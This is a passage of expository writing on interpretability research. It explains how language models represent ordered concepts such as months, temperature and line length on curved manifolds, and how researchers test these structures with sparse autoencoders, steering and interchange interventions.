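January then lies at (0.87, 0.50), August at (−0.50, −0.87) and December at (1, 0). January is 0.52 from December and 1.93 from August, which is nearly the full width of the circle. The coordinates contain the order of the months, the distance between any two of them, and the fact that the year wraps around. Readers who see only the labels "January" and "August" can supply this from their own knowledge of the calendar, but they can't tell whether the model's arrangement matches it.

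One coordinate isn't enough to tell the months apart on the circle. The first coordinate is 0.87 for both January and November, and the second is 0.50 for both January and May. The angle alone identifies a month's position on the circle, but the circle itself spans two dimensions. Such curves and surfaces are usually called manifolds. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes the term as partly convention and "partly hope", since nobody knows whether real activations meet the strict mathematical definition.

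Circles of this kind appear in language models. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) grouped SAE features from GPT-2 that had similar directions and plotted the activations that each group reconstructed. One group arranged the days of the week in a ring, in the right order, and two others did the same for the months and for the years of the twentieth century. They also found rings for days and months in Mistral 7B, a larger open model, and showed that such models use them in calendar arithmetic. The shapes are closer to cones than to flat rings, because the ring widens along another direction that tracks how strongly the concept is present.

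### When a feature cannot be split

Any two unrelated directions also span a plane, so a picture of points in a plane doesn't prove that the two dimensions belong together. Engels and colleagues therefore define when a feature is irreducible. For them, a feature is a function that gives each input on which it is active a point with one or more coordinates. They allow any rotation and shift of these coordinates, then divide them into two parts, **a** and **b**. The feature is reducible if some choice of rotation, shift and division makes its distribution either separable,

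$$p(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b}) = p(\mathbf{a})\,p(\mathbf{b}),$$

or a mixture,

$$p(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b}) = w\,p_1(\mathbf{a})\,\delta(\mathbf{b}) + (1-w)\,p_2(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b}), \qquad 0<w<1,$$

where the two terms never overlap. In a separable feature the parts are statistically independent, and the researchers suggest the latitude and longitude of places as an example. In a mixture, **b** stays at zero for a share *w* of the inputs, and all the other inputs lie elsewhere. Their example is a set of dog breeds in which each breed has its own direction and no two are active together. A feature is irreducible if no rotation or shift makes it separable or a mixture.

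The months circle is clearly not separable, because its two coordinates depend on each other. If the first coordinate is 0.87, the second must be 0.50 or −0.50, but if the first is unknown, the second could be any of seven values. For twelve equally common months, the two coordinates share at least 1.58 bits of information however the axes are rotated, whereas independent coordinates would share none.

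It is harder to show that the circle isn't a mixture. Read strictly, the definition counts twelve isolated points as a mixture, because a line through any two of them contains a sixth of the inputs. A ring would avoid this only if there were also activations in the gaps between the points. Engels and colleagues replace both conditions with graded scores, and for the days of the week they also looked for activations in the gaps. They gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" and plotted the activations in the plane of the weekday circle. The early versions lay closer to the previous day and the late ones closer to the next. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), the researcher Chris Olah gives this kind of continuity as a reason to speak of one multidimensional feature rather than several one-dimensional features that occur together. The evidence for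 continuity in this experiment is a plot without a numerical test, and it covers only the days of the week.

Nobody has estimated what share of a model's concepts lie on curves. Among 1,000 groups of GPT-2 features, the groups for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a score that combined the two conditions. Engels and colleagues don't know why they recognised so few others. There may not be many, the rest may need more than two dimensions, the search may have missed them, or the researchers may have looked at some without understanding them. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, a May 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, calls the evidence for curved structure "abundant and undeniable" and cites dozens of papers. Its examples include curves for colours, for years in history and for the number of characters in a line of text. These claims are compatible, because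 researchers have often found curves by looking for particular ordered concepts, which doesn't show how common curves are among all of a model's concepts.

### Twenty-three labels on one surface

The same essay gives an example of a manifold that can't be recognized from the labels on its parts. Goodfire found a surface in a language model's activations that orders words by how well they rhyme with "-ore", from perfect rhymes such as "door", through near-rhymes such as "car", to poor rhymes such as "wire". Reconstructing the surface takes 23 SAE features, each with a machine-written label. The labels include words beginning with "Hor", the word "Horde" in games and fantasy, absorption, human evolutionary history, "Petitioner" and similar terms in legal opinions, boundaries between XML tags, and the sides of right triangles. None of the 23 labels mentions rhyme or the end of a word.

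Goodfire calls the pieces "apparently-unrelated", which is a bit too strong. Seventeen of the labels name a word or string of letters containing "or", so a person with the whole list would soon see a pattern. But they would probably conclude that the features concern spelling, and would not discover that the words run in order from good rhymes to bad ones. Someone who investigates a single token usually sees only the few features that fired on it, and could not infer a rhyme from a label like "boundaries between XML tags".

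Some of these labels may also describe their features poorly, especially if the explainer saw mainly the strongest examples. The essay reports no test of whether the model uses the surface when it writes verse. The example is therefore good evidence that labels can hide a pattern in the activations, but weaker evidence about what the model does with it.

Temperature is a simpler case. When researchers give Llama 3.1 8B sentences like "Today it's 40 degrees Fahrenheit outside" with varying temperatures, the activations form a curve from cold to hot, and there is some evidence that the model uses this curve. According to Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a feature labelled "Cold weather and its effects" fires at the cold end, and one labelled "Extreme heat and its effects on activities and environments" fires at the hot end. Both labels are accurate for their part of the curve,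 but a reader with only these labels would think of two topics and not learn that the model also places mild temperatures in order between them.

The curve alone is weak evidence, because the sentences differ almost only in temperature, so any analysis of them would find temperature to be the main source of variation. Bhalla and colleagues therefore moved the activation along the curve while the model continued a sentence that ended in ", which is". The probabilities of words such as "freezing", "chilly", "nice", "hot" and "burning" changed smoothly as the activation moved.

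### Three ways to cover a curve

An SAE can only add up straight directions, so Bhalla and colleagues asked how it manages to reconstruct a curve at all. They start from a generalised picture of an activation **x**, as the sum of one point from each of a few manifolds:

$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_{i \in S} \mathbf{f}_i(m_i)$$

Here *S* is the small set of concepts present in the text, *m*ᵢ is a position on the manifold of concept *i*, and **f**ᵢ maps that position to a point in activation space. If every manifold is a straight ray, this reduces to the usual picture of concepts as directions.

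They distinguish three ways an SAE can represent one of these manifolds. In compact capture, a small fixed group of features serves as a set of axes. Two features are enough for the circle of months if the decoder adds an offset of (−1, −1), which is needed because feature strengths can't be negative. January then has strengths of 1.87 and 1.50, and August has 0.50 and 0.13. Both features fire on nearly every month. Someone who labelled the features from their strongest examples might call them "months around December" and "months around March", and would miss that they are the axes of a circle.

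In shattering, each feature is active only on its own stretch of the manifold. The months would have twelve features, from "January" to "December". Each label would describe its feature perfectly, but none would describe the circle that the months form.

Dilution lies between these extremes. Several overlapping features fire at each point, and the set of active features changes gradually along the curve. The total number of features is far larger than the number of axes needed to describe the curve.

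An SAE's training affects which of these occurs. With the axes above, reconstructing January takes a total strength of 1.87 + 1.50 = 3.37, while a dedicated January feature needs a strength of only 1. Both reconstructions are exact, so a penalty on total strength favours the dedicated feature whenever the dictionary has room for it. Engels and colleagues give a similar argument for why an SAE tends to learn many features for one circle. The separate "January" feature may therefore be an artifact of the SAE's training even if the circle is not.

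To test SAEs where the right answer is known, Bhalla and colleagues built artificial activations from geometric shapes. They made six variants each of circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments, scaled all 48 to the same size, and placed each in a random orientation in a 128-dimensional space. A typical activation was the sum of points from four shapes plus a little noise. They trained SAEs with 512 features on two million of these activations and varied *k*, the number of features that can be active at once, from 3 to 25.

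To score each shape, the researchers kept only about as many features as the shape has axes, two for a circle and four for a torus, and measured how much of the shape's variation those features reconstructed. Capture was best near *k* = 4. Below that, the shapes were split across unrelated groups of features, and well above it, redundant features accumulated at every point. Four shapes need about ten axes in total, on average, so even at the best setting the SAE could not give every shape a full set of features.

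For real activations, the team trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, using 500 million tokens of text and dictionaries of 32,768 or 65,536 features. For the main analysis, they kept only SAEs with a fraction of variance explained above 0.85. They then repeated the test on concepts such as temperature, age, colour, days and years. Reconstruction kept improving as they added features, and levelled off only well beyond the number of axes needed to represent each manifold. This pattern is dilution, the case in which single labels are hardest to interpret.

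The features for years are an example of dilution. Most of the SAEs had some features for the last digit, which fire once every ten years, and others that carry information about the decade. A reader could combine the labels "years ending in 7" and "the 1980s" to identify 1987, but neither label includes the order of the years.

Features from different types of SAE matched poorly, which is consistent with earlier signs that individual features are unstable. But when Bhalla and colleagues compared only activations from one manifold, the arrangement of its points was very similar across SAEs. This is expected, because any SAE that reconstructs activations well has to preserve their arrangement, but it is still evidence against the idea that one SAE's training created the curve. The researchers suggest that different SAEs may divide the same curve in different ways, which would explain unstable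 features and some of the splitting of features in larger dictionaries.

### Grouping features by when they fire

If single features are fragments, researchers need a way to find the ones that belong together. Engels and colleagues grouped features whose directions are similar. On the ideal months circle, this method links all the months only through a chain of neighbours. The January and December directions have a cosine similarity of 0.87, where 1 means the same direction. January and August have a similarity of −0.87, so comparing them directly would put them in different groups. The axes from compact capture are at right angles, so their similarity is zero.

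Bhalla and colleagues instead look at when features fire. They record each feature *i* as *s*ᵢ = 1 if it fires and −1 if it doesn't, and fit an Ising model, which physicists first used to describe magnets. In this model, the odds that feature *i* fires depend on which other features *j* are firing:

$$\ln\frac{P(s_i = 1)}{P(s_i = -1)} = 2h_i + 2\sum_{j \neq i} J_{ij}\,s_j$$

The number *h*ᵢ accounts for how often feature *i* fires overall. The coupling *J*ᵢⱼ measures how much features *i* and *j* depend on each other once all the others are taken into account. Features for two axes of the same circle tend to fire together, so their coupling is positive. "January" and "August" features almost never fire on the same token, so their coupling is negative. A strong coupling in either direction suggests that two features are related, so the method groups features by the coupling's absolute value.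 It then checks whether a few dimensions account for most of each group's variation, as they should if the group forms a manifold.

The team compared the Ising couplings with four other measures on nine features, three each for colours, days and temperature. The couplings and a simpler measure of how often one feature fires when another does separated the three concepts most cleanly. Similarity of direction failed to separate them. However, this was an easy test, because researchers had already chosen the nine features for their link to these concepts.

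When Bhalla and colleagues ran the full method on one SAE without telling it what to look for, it recovered groups of features for temperature, colours and political bias. It also found a group that nobody had looked for, which tracks how imprecise or error-prone a measurement is in scientific text. They still call the approach "a workaround, not a solution". In dilution, features on the same manifold have both positive and negative couplings, and a feature that responds to several concepts can blur the boundary between groups.

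### Steering along the curve

Plots and firing patterns can't show whether the shape of a manifold matters to the model, but causal interventions can. The usual way to steer a model is to add a fixed direction to its activations, which moves them in a straight line. If **h**₀ and **h**₁ are the average activations for two answers, the straight path between them is

$$\pi(t) = (1-t)\,\mathbf{h}_0 + t\,\mathbf{h}_1, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1$$

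Every month lies at a distance of 1 from the centre of the months circle, but the midpoint of the straight line between January and August, (0.18, −0.18), is only 0.26 from the centre. The shorter route around the circle from January to August passes through December, November, October and September.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared curved and straight paths through the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the model questions such as "What is four months after January?", averaged the activations for each correct answer, and drew a smooth curve through the averages. They drew a second curve through the model's normal output probabilities. Then they moved the activation from one answer to another in 50 steps, both along the activation curve and along a straight line.

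Along the curve, probability moved from each answer to the next in order, but along the straight line it jumped between answers that aren't neighbours, which the researchers call teleportation. In the weekday task in Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, the straight line also led the model to predict words that aren't days.

To measure how abnormal the outputs became, Wurgaft and colleagues took the model's output distribution *p* at each step and found the nearest distribution *q* on the curve of normal outputs. The distance between them is

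$$d(p,q) = -\log \sum_i \sqrt{p_i\,q_i}$$

which is zero when the two are identical. The table gives the total along the path. It also gives the correlation between distances in activation space and distances along the curve of normal outputs, which shows how well each way of measuring distance matches the model's behaviour.

| Task | Abnormality, curve | Abnormality, straight line | Distance correlation, curve | Distance correlation, straight line |
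|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.999 | 0.36 |

The curve has a built-in advantage in the steering comparison. The researchers drew it through the average activation for each intermediate answer, in an order they already knew. We would expect an activation typical of "November" to make the model more likely to answer "November".

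A test in the other direction avoids much of this problem. Wurgaft and colleagues specified a smooth sequence of outputs and used an optimiser to search for activations that would produce it. The resulting paths followed the activation curve better than a straight line did. For months, R² was 0.75 for the optimised path and 0.32 for the straight line, and the fit was similarly good for weekdays and letters. For ages, the values were only 0.47 and 0.24. So the curves for months, weekdays and letters seem to reflect something about how activations lead to outputs, but the evidence for ages is weaker.

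Mountain car is a standard exercise in which a car has to build up momentum to climb out of a valley. Researchers trained a small network to predict the next image of the car from the previous image and an action. The car's position is a single number, but the network's activations for different positions lie along a curve. The ends of the curve, which represent the left wall and the goal, nearly meet.

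When the researchers moved the activation along the string, the car in the predicted images rolled smoothly up the hill. When they moved it in a straight line between the same two positions, the car blurred or appeared in an ambiguous place, then jumped to its destination. Straight-line distances between activations barely correlated with distances along the output curve (0.06), while distances along the string correlated almost perfectly (0.99). The 0.99 is weaker evidence than it looks, because in this experiment Wurgaft and colleagues calculated the "output" positions from the same activations rather than from the predicted images. The images are better evidence, and they also show that the label "position" can be correct and still mislead someone who assumes the concept lies along one direction.

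### Whether the fault lies with the words

If the five words "sound of the word ending" can describe the rhyme surface, then the 23 labels are puzzling because each describes only a fragment of it, not because language is too poor for what the model represents. A longer description of the "Horde" feature would not have helped, because the rhyme is visible only across the group of features.

This objection is largely right about the examples found so far. "Month", "temperature" and "position" are single words, and even the manifold that nobody had looked for has a simple description. Wurgaft and colleagues also produced a manifold that had no name in advance. They assigned arbitrary words to the nodes of a 5 × 5 grid and gave a language model a long random walk across it, so that each word was followed by one of its neighbours. The activations formed a curved sheet that matched the grid, and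 the researchers could steer the model's predictions up and down the grid without moving them sideways. This arrangement has nothing to do with the words' ordinary meanings, but "position on a 5 × 5 grid" describes it well.

A name for the whole manifold can still leave out the exact spacing. "Months, evenly spaced in calendar order" fully describes an ideal circle, but the grid's sheet bulges into something like half a sphere because random walks visit the inner nodes more often than the outer ones. Fully describing that shape would take numbers or a picture, and so would saying how much further "wire" is from "door" than "car" is.

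The examples are also a biased sample. Researchers mostly looked for manifolds of concepts with a known order, and fitting smooth curves through the averages depends on knowing that order. Wurgaft and colleagues have not tested concepts such as refusal, flattery or persuasion, and say these may need a different kind of description. A manifold that nobody could name would probably have ended up among the high-scoring groups that Engels and colleagues could not interpret.

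### What a linear method can still read

Another objection is that linear methods can still work when concepts lie along curves. Olah's note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* distinguishes the claim that each concept occupies a single dimension from the claim that concepts combine by addition and become more intense by scaling. People often conflate the two when they call a representation linear. A circle is compatible with the second claim but not the first. Olah thinks the second matters more, since most interpretability work could adapt to multidimensional features with little change. Engels and colleagues agree that their circles are linear in the sense that each lies in a plane.

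A linear probe can easily read a single value from the circle. It scores an activation by how far the activation points along a chosen direction. If that direction is January's, (0.87, 0.50), then on an ideal circle January scores 1, December and February score 0.87, and August scores −0.87, so a cut-off of 0.93 picks out January without error. A fixed cut-off can fail if the concept's intensity varies, because February at 1.2 times the usual intensity scores 1.04. Using twelve probes, one for each month, and taking the highest score solves that problem. A probe for "January" can therefore be correct even when the months lie on a circle, and its success is not evidence that they lie on a line.

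Olah describes such a manifold as something like an infinite collection of one-dimensional features, one for each point, none of which is privileged. This fits the finding that different SAEs learn different features for the same curve. It also means that a label such as "January" can correctly describe a direction that isn't a natural unit of the model.

A linear score doesn't measure how much something is January, so February's 0.87 does not mean that the model is 87% of the way to January. Suppose an SAE feature has the January direction and an encoder offset of −0.8. It fires at 0.20 on January and at 0.07 on December and February. The weaker firings follow from the shape of the curve, but they look like noise or a labelling mistake to someone checking the label "January". If this explains some of the weak firings that labels fail to predict, those firings should fall on neighbouring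 values and fade with distance. Bhalla and colleagues saw this pattern in some of the features that represent years, whose strength rises and falls smoothly over a limited stretch of the curve.

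## Testing whether the model uses the structure researchers see

A plot of the months circle shows how the months' activations relate to each other, but not whether later layers use the circle. The training text alone could produce it, because "January" and "February" occur in similar sentences, and so do "December" and "January". A model that gives similar activations to words with similar uses may therefore arrange the months in a ring, even if it never uses the ring in a calculation. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies that trace such shapes to symmetries and correlations in the training data.

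*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives a thought experiment in which a neuron has a perfect label but no function. A language model gets one extra neuron, which outputs −1 when the subject of a sentence is masculine and +1 when it is feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the new model behaves exactly like the original on every input. The label "gender of the subject" would pass any test based only on when the neuron fires. To find out that the neuron does nothing, researchers have to change its activation and look at the model's output.

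### Swapping part of one run into another

The usual test is an interchange intervention, a form of activation patching. Researchers begin with a guess about the algorithm that a model follows. For questions like "What month is two months after April?", they might guess that the model finds the starting month, finds the number of months to add, and combines the two. The test then has four steps:

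1. Run the model on one question, such as "six months after October", and save its activation at a chosen layer and token.
2. Run the model on another question, such as "two months after April", and replace part of its activation with the same part of the saved one.
3. Work out what the guessed algorithm would answer after a swap of the corresponding quantity.
4. Compare this prediction with the model's output.

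The correct answer to "two months after April" is June. If the part copied from "six months after October" holds the starting month, the answer should change to December, two months after October. If it holds the number of months to add, the answer should be October, six months after April. If it holds the finished answer, the answer should be April, six months after October. The predictions differ, so the test shows what the copied part carries as well as whether it has any effect.

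The measure of success is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the model's output *y* matches the algorithm's output *a*:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\,y_n = a_n\,]$$

The term in the sum is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Random guessing among the twelve months would score about 8%. Trying every pair of inputs is often impractical, so researchers estimate the score from a random sample, as *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains.

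This test is based on the theory of causal abstraction. In this theory, an algorithm is a correct simplified description of a network if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes the theory as a common language for interpretability, to help researchers avoid "just-so" stories about models.

A quantity rarely has a set of neurons to itself, so researchers usually copy a subspace, meaning the activation's coordinates along a few chosen directions. Let the columns of a matrix **R** be *k* directions of length 1 at right angles to each other, and let **h**ₒ and **h**꜀ be the activations on the original question and on the one that supplies the copied part. The new activation is

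$$\mathbf{h} = \mathbf{h}_o + \mathbf{R}\left(\mathbf{R}^\top\mathbf{h}_c - \mathbf{R}^\top\mathbf{h}_o\right)$$

This swap sets the *k* coordinates to their values in the other run and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. To find suitable directions, distributed alignment search (DAS) trains **R** until the swaps produce the predicted outputs, while keeping the model's weights fixed.

### How Llama adds six months to August

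Engels and colleagues showed that models use the months circle in calendar arithmetic. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B does the calculation itself with ordinary addition. To find the month six months after August, it treats August as the number 8, adds 6 to get 14, and only then converts 14 to February. A natural guess had been that the model moves halfway round the circle from August to February, and small networks trained only on addition that wraps around, like the hours on a clock, do calculate with circular representations.

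They first used DAS to find where the model combines its inputs. At the last token of the question, just before the MLP in layer 18, they could swap the starting month or the number of months with over 95% accuracy. Just after that MLP, accuracy for the starting month fell by about 80 points, while accuracy for the finished answer rose to 100%. Weekdays, hours and ordinary sums showed a similar pattern at the same layer. They found the circle throughout on the word for the starting month, but at the last token they could not reliably find a circle of answers until layers 22 to 25.

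That delay is only modest evidence against the circle, because the search covered just the five directions in which activations varied most. Swaps between different kinds of question are more convincing evidence. When Feucht and colleagues copied the answer subspace from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February", whatever the question asked. Such swaps succeeded about as often as the model answers month questions correctly without intervention. For weekdays and hours, they succeeded at least 40% of the time.

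In the other direction, copying from "six months after August" into a sum made the model answer 14. Swaps from month questions gave the predicted number over 60% of the time, if answers exactly 100 too high count as correct, and never made the model name a month. They also kept 3 apart from 15, which both correspond to March and would be the same point on a circle with twelve positions. When the model got the month question wrong, 63% of the swaps still gave the correct sum, such as 30 for "twenty months after October". In many of its mistakes, the model adds correctly but fails to turn the sum into a month.

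DAS trained on each kind of question separately, so it could not have learned these swaps between tasks. Results on the swaps are therefore better evidence than a high score on the task on which DAS chose the directions.

The sum also lies on circles, but they differ from the calendar's. On a circle with period *T*, the number *n* is at the angle 2π*n*/*T*, so numbers with the same remainder after division by *T* share a point. Feucht and colleagues found circles with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The circle with period 2 separates odd numbers from even ones, and the circle with period 10 gives the last digit. All six periods divide 100, so 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle, which would explain the answers that were 100 too high.

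When the researchers moved activations on these circles to the position of a different sum, the model's answer shifted to the matching month, weekday or hour. They had to make the circles ten times their normal size to get this effect, which suggests that other parts of the activation also influence the answer. They traced most of the layer's contribution to addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in its MLP. Setting these to zero cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while setting all the others to zero cut it only to 86%.

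Goodfire's *The Neural Geometry Series* (2026) summarises the mechanism as a general-purpose addition module that works on circular representations of numbers. So Llama uses curved structure to add, but the curves represent numbers rather than months. "Months in a circle" accurately describes the activations on the word "August", and that circle may well supply the input to the addition, but the phrase would be wrong as a description of how the model adds. The study covers one model and only questions that count forwards, not ones like "four months before July", and it doesn't explain how the model gets from 14 to February.

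### Training a model on its own geometry

If Llama calculates with these number circles, making them more regular might improve its answers. Todd and colleagues tested this on a harder set of month questions, with sums up to 96, on which Llama's accuracy was 36.3%. They trained a low-rank adapter, a small set of extra weights, only to move the activations for each starting month and each number of months towards evenly spaced points on circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 20. They did not score the model's answers during this training. Accuracy rose to 73.3%, slightly above the 71.9% achieved with an adapter trained in the usual way on correct answers. Both adapters were trained only on sums up to 24.

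The tidier circles alone did not produce the improvement. When the researchers copied the adapted model's positions on the circles into the original model, accuracy rose only from 36.3% to 37.3%, no more than when they copied random directions. Copying the 16 directions in which the two models differed most recovered most of the gain, so the adapter had also changed something outside the circles that was needed for the better answers. This fits the earlier finding that many of Llama's mistakes happen after the addition. The researchers used the geometry to decide where to train, but the experiment doesn't show that untidy circles caused the errors.

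### Counting characters to the end of a line

Line breaking is a clearer case of a model using the curve that researchers saw. In text wrapped to a fixed width, a model has to predict a line break when the next word won't fit, although its input doesn't include the number of characters in each token. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In the paper's main example, lines hold at most 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the next word is "aluminum". The word doesn't fit, so the model predicts a line break. In a matching text where the next word is "tin", it continues the line.

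A linear probe could read the number of characters in the current line from early activations almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.985. When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and capturing 95% of its variation took six dimensions. As with the months, the probe's accuracy doesn't mean that the values lie on a line. Ten features divide the curve into overlapping stretches, such as 35 to 55 characters.

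Labels had done little to help the researchers find this. At first they saw dozens of features that were vaguely about line breaks, and they couldn't tell the features apart by reading the texts that activated them. They saw the differences clearly only when they tested the features on artificial texts with controlled line widths.

The curve has a use that a single direction would not. To notice that a line is nearly full, the model must compare the current count *i* with the line width *k*. It does this in attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, which compare two activations by multiplying their coordinates and adding up the results. If each number lay along a single direction, the comparison would give something like *i* × *k*, which keeps growing and has no peak near the end of the line. Suppose instead that the count lies on a circle at the angle *iθ* and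 the width at *kθ*. A head can rotate one of them by *εθ* before comparing, which gives

$$\cos\big((k - i - \varepsilon)\,\theta\big)$$

This is highest when *ε* characters remain, whatever the line width, provided the angles are small enough that the numbers don't wrap around. The real curve is more complicated than a circle, but Gurnee and colleagues found heads whose weights rotate it in much this way. Before the rotation, the directions for count and width had a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. Afterward, the similarity was close to 1 for counts slightly below the width. Several heads use different offsets because a single head would respond almost identically to 5 and 17 remaining characters.

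Interventions confirmed that the model uses this part of the activation. Deleting the subspace that contains the curve had a large effect on predictions only where the next token was a line break. In the aluminum example, the researchers changed whether the model broke the line by subtracting the average activation for the true count and adding the average for another count, only within the subspace's six dimensions. These results show that the subspace carries the count, but a different arrangement of the counts within it might have produced the same results. The evidence that the model uses the curve's shape comes mainly from the weights of the attention heads.

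Gurnee and colleagues also used their understanding of the mechanism to cause errors with text alone. Some of the heads that normally attend to the previous line break also attend to "@@", a marker used in listings of code changes. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the aluminum example without changing the length of the line, the model no longer predicted the line break correctly. They then tried 180 two-character strings. Most had only a moderate effect, and the most disruptive were mainly strings used in code or as separators. Strings that drew more of the heads' attention tended to disrupt the prediction more. Because this test changes only the input, it avoids the objection that the researchers forced the model into a state it would never reach by itself.

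Todd and colleagues found a similar helix in Llama 3.1 8B. The model needs it to break lines well, since deleting the three directions that contain the helix sharply increased line-breaking errors, whereas deleting three random directions did not. But a more regular helix doesn't guarantee better line breaks. When they trained an adapter to bring the helix closer to an ideal shape, the average error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3. An ordinary adapter, trained on correct line breaks, reduced it to 4.6, although its helix was further from the ideal (an R² of 0.73, against 0.93).

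### Swaps that open a dormant pathway

A swap can change the output as predicted even if the model never uses the copied subspace to compute its output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show this with a network that copies its input *x* to its output. Its three hidden units have the values (*x*, 0, *x*), and the output is their sum weighted by 0, 2 and 1. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero, so only the third passes the input on.

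Suppose we now copy the activation along (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), a direction that mixes the first two units equally, from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is exactly the output for input 5, even though the swap never changes the third unit. The swap works because the shared direction carries the difference between the inputs from the first unit to the second, which was inactive before the swap.

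Makelov and colleagues argue that the same thing happens in GPT-2 Small. The model is given a sentence that says Mary and John went to a shop and stops after "John gave a bottle of milk to". It should answer "Mary", and to do so it tracks which of the two names came first. They used DAS to find a direction for this information in two places, the MLP of layer 8 and the residual stream after that layer. They measured how much of the model's preference for the correct name each swap removed, where removing 100% makes the two names equally likely on average.

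| Part copied from the other sentence | Preference removed | Answers that changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part that cannot affect the MLP's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

If the MLP normally carried the order of the names, copying its whole activation should have changed the output at least slightly in the expected way. Only copying the isolated direction did so, and most of that effect disappeared when the researchers removed a component that cannot influence the output by itself. They therefore call the MLP result an interpretability illusion. They regard the direction in the residual stream as genuine, so they don't object to interchange interventions in general.

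Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They apply the same check to the third unit of the small network, the one that really passes the input on. Copying this unit's value from a run on input 5 into a run on input 1 gives an output of 5. But part of this direction also has no effect on the output, because changes in the second and third units can cancel out. With that part removed, the swap gives only 1.8, so the correct explanation would fail the check. Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction is artificial in the small network, since rotating its hidden units exchanges the roles. They reply that in GPT-2 such a rotation would have to mix different components of the model.

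Wu and colleagues also note that the MLP direction changed only 4.2% of the answers, which they would count as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues consider the 46.7% shift more informative, because several components may each contribute part of a signal, and three like this one would together change the answer. On either view, a successful swap in a small subspace is weak evidence for a label if swapping the whole component does nothing.

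### Maps that can fit any algorithm

DAS looks for a quantity along straight directions. If a model stored the quantity in a more complicated form, researchers could first pass the activation through a flexible, reversible function, swap part of the result, and convert it back. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no limit on this function, swaps can match any algorithm to any network that solves the task. The proof assumes, among other things, that every layer preserves all information about the input and that some activation in each layer can produce any given output. A sufficiently flexible function can then work out the input from the activation, carry out the algorithm itself, and choose an activation that produces the required answer, so the match would reveal nothing about how the network solves the task.

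In tests on sentences like the one about Mary and John, with a neural network as the flexible function, interchange accuracy reached 100% even on language models with random weights. The method therefore found the claimed structure in models that had learned nothing.

The flexible function's accuracy fell to a low level when the test sentences used names that were absent from its training sentences, which suggests that it had memorised how to handle particular names. Sutter, Minder and colleagues conclude that generalisation to new inputs should be central to such tests, and Wu and colleagues ask the same of DAS. Limiting the function to linear directions also helped. During a model's training, the accuracy of linear swaps rose roughly in step with the model's own ability and came close to 100% only at the end. But a linear function will miss any quantity that a model stores in a nonlinear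 form, and there is no agreed way to decide how much flexibility to allow.

So far this has mattered less for language models than it might have. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that uses a quantity stored in a non-linear form. The curves for months and character counts are not exceptions, because each lies in a subspace with a few straight axes, and researchers can swap the whole subspace without needing a flexible function.

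Linear methods can still produce false matches. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy, and one proposed explanation is that it tracks whether to carry a one. If so, copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Ordinary DAS had failed to find a carry variable. Sutter, Yao and colleagues allowed a slightly more flexible linear function, and the swaps began to work. But when they deleted the two dimensions they had found, the model still got 98.8% of the sums right. The function had combined two unrelated directions, one that separates sums with a carry from those without and one that changes the answer by ten. They call this a parasite feature.

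To detect such cases, they moved activations throughout the two dimensions and mapped the effect on the output. In the carry example, the direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the one that changed the answer. The two directions lined up for a feature that tracks whether a verb should be singular or plural, which is useful for predicting text. Deleting a part is a less conclusive test because a model can sometimes compensate for the loss.

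The month result, from the same model, does better on these tests. Feucht and colleagues used only ordinary DAS, and their swaps worked between tasks on which DAS had not been trained jointly. The model's addition also depends on the 28 neurons that write to the subspace DAS found.

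## The case that short descriptions of neurons are enough

Feucht and colleagues traced most of one layer's contribution to addition in Llama to 28 neurons, so neurons may be better units to describe than researchers have assumed. In October and November 2026, researchers at Goodfire and Anthropic argued that most neurons do something a person can describe in a short phrase. The field had turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs) because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, an impression these researchers consider mostly wrong. If they are right, much of the apparent complexity behind a label comes from poor tools.

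### Cats, cars and V shapes

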